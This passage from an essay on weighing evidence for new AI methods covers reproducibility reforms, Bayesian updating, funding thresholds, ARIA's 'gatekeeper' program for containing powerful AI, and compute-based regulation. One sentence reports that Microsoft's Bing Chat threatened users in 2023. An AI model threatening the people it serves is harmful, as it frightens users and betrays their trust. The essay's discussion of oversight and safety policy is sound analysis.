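Skeptics can be just as wrong about new methods. In Bouthillier and colleagues' simulation, single runs missed three quarters of the real improvements. In the example of 1,000 ideas, 168 of the 200 useful ones never reached publication, and a skeptic who tried each of those once would have seen nothing impressive. Someone who dismissed every new architecture proposed in 2017 would probably have been right about most of them but wrong about the transformer. Rejecting a claim therefore requires the same evidence as making one, including enough runs and a properly tuned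 version of the method.

### Checklists, preregistration and refutation tracks

Checklists are the most common remedy. In 2019, NeurIPS began requiring one from all authors, with questions about data, settings and error bars. It also encouraged authors to share code and invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to about three quarters in a year, but Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the program improved the quality of research. Only 34 percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

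Coakley and colleagues later looked for an effect of checklists and similar guidelines at five conferences, tracking seven kinds of documentation at each. Only 15 of the 35 trends improved faster after the conference introduced its guideline, which is no better than chance. The clearest exception was the description of hardware, mainly at NeurIPS. The test is somewhat biased against checklists, because a practice that most authors have already adopted cannot keep spreading at the same speed. Still, sharing was growing quickly before the checklists were introduced, so they account for little of the growth.

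Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) proposed a more demanding checklist, REFORMS, for scientists who use machine learning. Its 32 questions include ones about leakage and whether the findings apply beyond the data studied. No study appears to have tested whether papers that use it contain fewer errors. Pineau and colleagues cite evidence that a checklist for clinical trials made reports more complete, which makes them easier to check but doesn't guarantee that their conclusions are correct.

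Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect results, is supported by stronger evidence. The gap between 96 and 44 percent in psychology is far too large to be due to chance, though some of it may come from differences in the kinds of studies people register. Full preregistration is a poor fit for the development stage of AI research, when researchers change their designs every day, but it suits the final test well. Researchers making a claim could publish the baseline, the tuning budget, the number of runs and the margin that would count as success, then run the comparison once and report the result whatever it is.

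A third remedy is to reward people for finding errors. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, argue that conferences have no robust way to correct mistaken papers they have accepted, and that researchers need a respected place to publish corrections. NeurIPS has since moved partway toward this. *MLRC 2026* announces that reproducibility studies will have an official track for the first time at the December 2026 NeurIPS meeting, and that careful failures to reproduce a result are as welcome as confirmations. A journal must first accept each study, which should filter out careless refutations but also delays corrections.

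The new track has no results to judge yet. The best evidence that public checking leads to corrections comes from the ICML event. Abid reports that several authors later confirmed the errors participants had found and began to fix them. But both efforts cover conference papers, and many new-paradigm claims appear only on company websites. Outsiders can't rerun the experiments behind those claims unless the company releases its code or gives them access to the system.

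## How much evidence each decision needs

People often have to decide about a new system before anyone outside the company has tested it. A funder, a customer and a regulator can reasonably reach different decisions from the same evidence, because each has something different to lose from a mistake.

### Pursuing a claim and accepting it

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, or treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, or judging it worth more work. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) explains that scientists often pursue ideas they do not believe. Acceptance depends on what a theory has already achieved, while pursuit depends on what it might achieve and the resources needed to find out.

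Laudan suggested judging whether a theory deserves pursuit by how quickly it has been solving problems. Duerr and Fischer object that progress may be slow only because few people are working on the theory. General relativity produced many results in its first decade, stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, and then revived. By Laudan's test, physicists should have dropped it in 1940. Duerr and Fischer would weigh the expected gain in knowledge against the resources required. Some projects are worth pursuing because either result would be informative. Physicists would have learned something important from the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

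Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, proposed a test for whole research programs. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls a series of theories progressive if each new version predicts surprising facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if the new versions only explain away old failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example of Halley's comet, which returned about 76 years after Halley observed it, as he had predicted using Newton's theory. A surprising prediction would probably fail if the theory were false, so Lakatos was in effect asking for evidence with a high likelihood ratio.

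Logical Intelligence made a bold prediction of this kind when it blamed LLMs' failures at sudoku on "an inherent structural limitation". Eight months later, newer LLMs solved about half of a set of very hard puzzles. If the company now argued only that LLMs solve sudoku too expensively, it would be making a good commercial point but abandoning its original claim.

A funder cannot use Lakatos's test to decide when to stop funding a research program, because a degenerating program can recover, as neural networks did once they had suitable hardware. The test is more useful if claimants date their predictions. For example, a funder can check the prediction "By next December, our design will need half the compute of a transformer at 8 billion parameters."

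### A worked update

Suppose a start-up claims that its new principle makes its models more accurate, and a funder gives the claim a 5 percent chance of being true. That is close to the success rate in tests by Zhao and colleagues, where only one of 19 transformer modifications was both clearly better than the standard design and trainable at the larger size. The funder then sees three favorable results and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each. The ratios are made up for illustration.

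| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.053 | 5% |
| The start-up's own benchmark | 1.5 | 0.079 | 7% |
| An independent matched comparison | 5 | 0.39 | 28% |
| An ablation that supports the principle | 3 | 1.18 | 54% |

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the three tests would not all go wrong for the same reason. But all three might use the same dataset, and that dataset might contain a leak that only the new design can exploit. To see how much this matters, suppose a true claim passes the three tests with probabilities 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, and a false one with probabilities 0.6, 0.15 and 0.2, which gives the ratios in the table. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance of a leak that would make the system pass every test whether or not the claim is true. Then

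P(passes all three if true) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.75 × 0.6) ≈ 0.46

P(passes all three if false) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.15 × 0.2) ≈ 0.12

The combined ratio falls from 22.5 to about 4, and the final probability falls from 54 percent to 17 percent. A small chance of a shared flaw lowers them this much because a false claim would rarely pass all three tests without a leak, so a leak is the most likely explanation when one does pass. More tests on the same dataset would barely raise the probability. One test on fresh data with a ratio of 5 would bring it back to 51 percent.

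### When to act

Let *G* be the gain from acting if the claim is true, *L* the loss from acting if it is false, and *p* the probability that it is true. Acting is better than doing nothing if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

A pilot grant might gain 9 units if the claim is true and lose 1 if it is false, so the threshold for funding it is a 10 percent chance that the claim is true. Replacing an existing safeguard with the new system might gain 1 unit if the system is as safe as its developers say and lose 9 if it is not, so the threshold for replacing it is a 90 percent chance that the developers are right.

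| Decision | Threshold | Own benchmark only (7%) | Plus comparison (28%) | Plus ablation (54%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot grant | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replace a safeguard | 90% | No | No | No |

The claim has a 28 percent chance of being true, so it is probably false, but the grant is still worth making. Allowing for a possible leak lowers the chance to 17 percent, which is still above the grant's threshold. To justify replacing the safeguard, the funder would need further evidence about safety, not accuracy, with a ratio of about 8, or about 43 if the leak is possible.

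The funder can commission the matched comparison before deciding, rather than deciding at 7 percent, and make the grant only if the result is favorable. On the numbers above, this plan is worth about 0.35 units before subtracting the cost of the comparison, so the comparison is worth commissioning if it costs less than about a third of the loss from a failed grant.

The funder can also reduce the loss by requiring that failed pilots be published. If publication would save other laboratories enough wasted effort to recover half the loss, *L* drops to 0.5 and the threshold to about 5 percent. The start-up's own benchmark would then be enough evidence. A funder that requires publication can therefore justify backing ideas that are less likely to succeed.

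Nobody knows *G* and *L* exactly, and people who want a grant have a strong incentive to exaggerate *G*. But to use the formula, they still have to state how much they think success is worth and who would bear the losses from failure.

### The proposal to fund neuro-symbolic AI

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic AI, in which people write the rules and facts that a program uses. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment in neuro-symbolic AI over five years, including $200 million in the first. The aim is to produce systems reliable enough for uses where a failure could injure people.

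The plan's average of $300 million a year is large for this field but small compared with what private companies spend on LLMs. According to Carchidi's *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning*, federal AI research funding in fiscal 2024 included $531 million from the National Science Foundation, $322 million from the defense research agency DARPA and $285 million from the National Institutes of Health. The plan's average is about a quarter of those three amounts combined.

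Carchidi's main evidence is that language models are unreliable. In tests of planning how to stack blocks, OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, solved 97.8 percent of the standard problems but only 23.6 percent of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, solved all of them. In another study, GPT-4o's score on MMLU varied by up to 45.6 points depending on which single character separated the examples in the prompt.

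These results show that some older LLMs were unreliable and that a symbolic planner is reliable on problems someone has already written in its formal language. Neither result comes from a neuro-symbolic system. Combining the planner's reliability with the LLM's ability to handle almost any request is the hard part, and LLMs would have failed these tests whether or not that combination is possible. The failures therefore have a likelihood ratio near 1 for the claim that neuro-symbolic AI will work. They increase *G*, because a reliable system is worth more if the existing ones are unreliable, but the newer models' sudoku results suggest that *G* has probably shrunk since then.

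Better evidence exists than the report cites. Claude, a neural network, wrote proofs about 123 software libraries, and a symbolic program checked each proof. This is neuro-symbolic AI on a broad definition, and it worked on real software. It also weakens the case for public funding, because a leading AI company has already paid for this kind of hybrid.

Carchidi calls the field "a long shot" and defends the plan as a hedge. Carchidi points out that neural networks also once looked unpromising, and that public money supported pioneers such as John Hopfield in the 1980s. This is a fair argument for pursuing the field, but neural networks are one long shot that succeeded, and the argument leaves out all those that failed.

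A hedge should be cheap to abandon. Suppose, purely for illustration, that success would be worth a net $13.5 billion. Committing the full $1.5 billion at once would make sense only if the chance of success were above 10 percent. If the first $200 million could reveal reliably whether the idea works, the threshold would be

0.2 / (13.5 + 0.2) ≈ 1.5%

One year is too short to get such a clear answer, but even an imperfect review would lower the threshold. The plan instead raises spending every year and doesn't specify any result that would stop it. DARPA has funded a neuro-symbolic program called ANSR since fiscal 2023, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), so ANSR's results would be a good place to start a first review.

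Carchidi asks for a working group to spend three to six months setting an agenda for research on how to evaluate these systems. The group would sensibly focus on realistic conditions instead of fixed sets of test questions. But its metrics would be specific to neuro-symbolic systems, its members would be people who avoid relying heavily on data-driven methods, and it would also list the techniques to fund. AXIOM's games have the same problem, because supporters of the design also created its test. A better group would include skeptics and would run LLMs, ordinary software and hybrids on the same tasks.

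### Safeguarded AI

Britain has already run an experiment of this kind. *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million program at ARIA, a government agency that funds high-risk research. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set it up in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. The hope was that governments and companies would then agree to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

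In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the program's £18 million call for teams to develop specialized machine learning. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, that general models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway, and that ARIA would probably have selected no team. ARIA later dropped the next round of applications to physical systems too. It wrote that fast progress had falsified its hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

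In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, the program's new director, sets out the current plan and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The program, which ends in 2027, now builds open-source tools with which AI agents can write and check proofs, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier DARPA program offers a good precedent, as its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

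ARIA handled the pursuit well. It named the assumption that had failed and moved almost a third of its budget away from work that had lost its purpose. In Lakatos's terms, a successful prediction also supports the new plan. In November 2025, Dalrymple suggested that AI might make formal verification faster and cheaper, and the proofs about 123 libraries appeared within a year. Others made the same prediction, so its success is weak evidence for ARIA's approach in particular.

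The original, more ambitious claim was that a gatekeeper can keep a powerful AI agent from causing harm. That claim remains untested, and none of this is a reason to accept it. A verified firewall would show only that AI can help make software secure. Ammann also lists as an open question how well AI alignment methods will keep working if capabilities advance a lot or the paradigm changes.

### Rules based on compute, revenue and use

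Regulators face the acceptance question more often than funders do, and they rarely ask how a system works. The European Union's AI Act classifies many systems by use. For example, an AI system that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk whether it is a transformer or another kind of neural network. For general-purpose models, the Act presumes "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

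The rules for the largest models usually wouldn't cover a small developer with an efficient design. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B with about 7.6 × 10²² operations. The EU's threshold is about 130 times higher, and California's is about 1,300 times higher. But if a European bank used Steerling-8B to score loan applicants, the rules for high-risk uses would apply regardless of Guide Labs' size or the model's labelled concepts.

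Compute thresholds work badly if a new paradigm is as efficient as its inventors promise. If a design needed only a hundredth of the usual compute, it could match an LLM trained with 10²⁶ operations using 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but argue that it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate systems well themselves. This is reasonable as long as most developers need similar amounts of compute for similar abilities. A large gain in efficiency would be a reason to lower the thresholds or to test capabilities directly.

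### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Casper and colleagues wrote mainly to answer people who want stronger evidence before governments regulate AI. They quote a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors said that before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". This position is attractive because a badly designed rule can burden useful products without preventing any harm, and it is often hard to repeal.

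Casper and colleagues reply that such demands can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the article's seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose, which is relevant but does not make the article's argument wrong.

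Another of their examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. With 95 percent confidence, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent. Anyone who required direct evidence of a disaster before stopping launches would have approved the tenth.

Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures of this kind.

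The two sides look closer than their rhetoric suggests when the decision threshold is applied to specific measures. A ban on a useful product needs strong evidence, as Bommasani and colleagues say, because its *L* is large, but a duty to report accidents has a small *L* and needs little. Advocates of evidence-based policy have since recommended several measures with a small *L* themselves, including incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They also suggest agreeing in advance which findings would trigger which response, so that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on a plan.

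People still disagree somewhat about how small *L* is. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering a system "practically negligible". That is fair for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but fifteen duties could seriously burden a start-up with ten employees. This is a good reason to keep a size threshold.

### Exemptions and subsidies for safer systems

A research subsidy is a decision to pursue an idea, so a government can offer one on fairly weak evidence if it pays in stages and requires publication. A subsidy for buying the system needs stronger evidence. If a government gave hospitals a tax credit for choosing AI that is "interpretable by design", it would be assuming that the design helps doctors catch mistakes. It would need a trial with doctors to support that assumption, because in the apartment-price experiments, faithful explanations made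 people worse at noticing large errors.

An exemption from a safety rule removes an existing safeguard, so it should usually require strong evidence. A company may oppose regulation because nobody has proved its product dangerous, and then ask for an exemption even though nobody has proved it safe. Regulators who require strong evidence of danger before imposing a burdensome restriction should require equally strong evidence of safety before removing a valuable protection.

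Exemptions from reporting are especially hard to justify because they remove evidence that would be needed to reverse them. Suppose a regulator excused companies from reporting injuries caused by objective-driven robots, on the grounds that the robots' guardrails make injuries unlikely. This would save some paperwork, but if the guardrails failed, the regulator might not find out until well after others did.

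Developers of new systems can fairly complain that regulators wrote many rules with LLMs in mind. A requirement to test how a chatbot responds to dangerous questions makes little sense for Jev, which can only choose from a programmer's list. High thresholds can also keep a safer product off the market while a more dangerous one stays in use. The formula accounts for this because *G* includes the harm that the existing system does. If the old safeguard fails so often that *G* and *L* are equal, the threshold falls from 90 percent to 50 percent. A regulator can lower it further by letting the new system run alongside the old safeguard for a year, which reduces *L* and produces a record of both.

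Regulators should relax requirements only on the basis of test results or a safety case for a particular use, not the name of the architecture. If "neuro-symbolic" systems faced lighter requirements, any company could qualify by attaching a few hand-written rules to an LLM.
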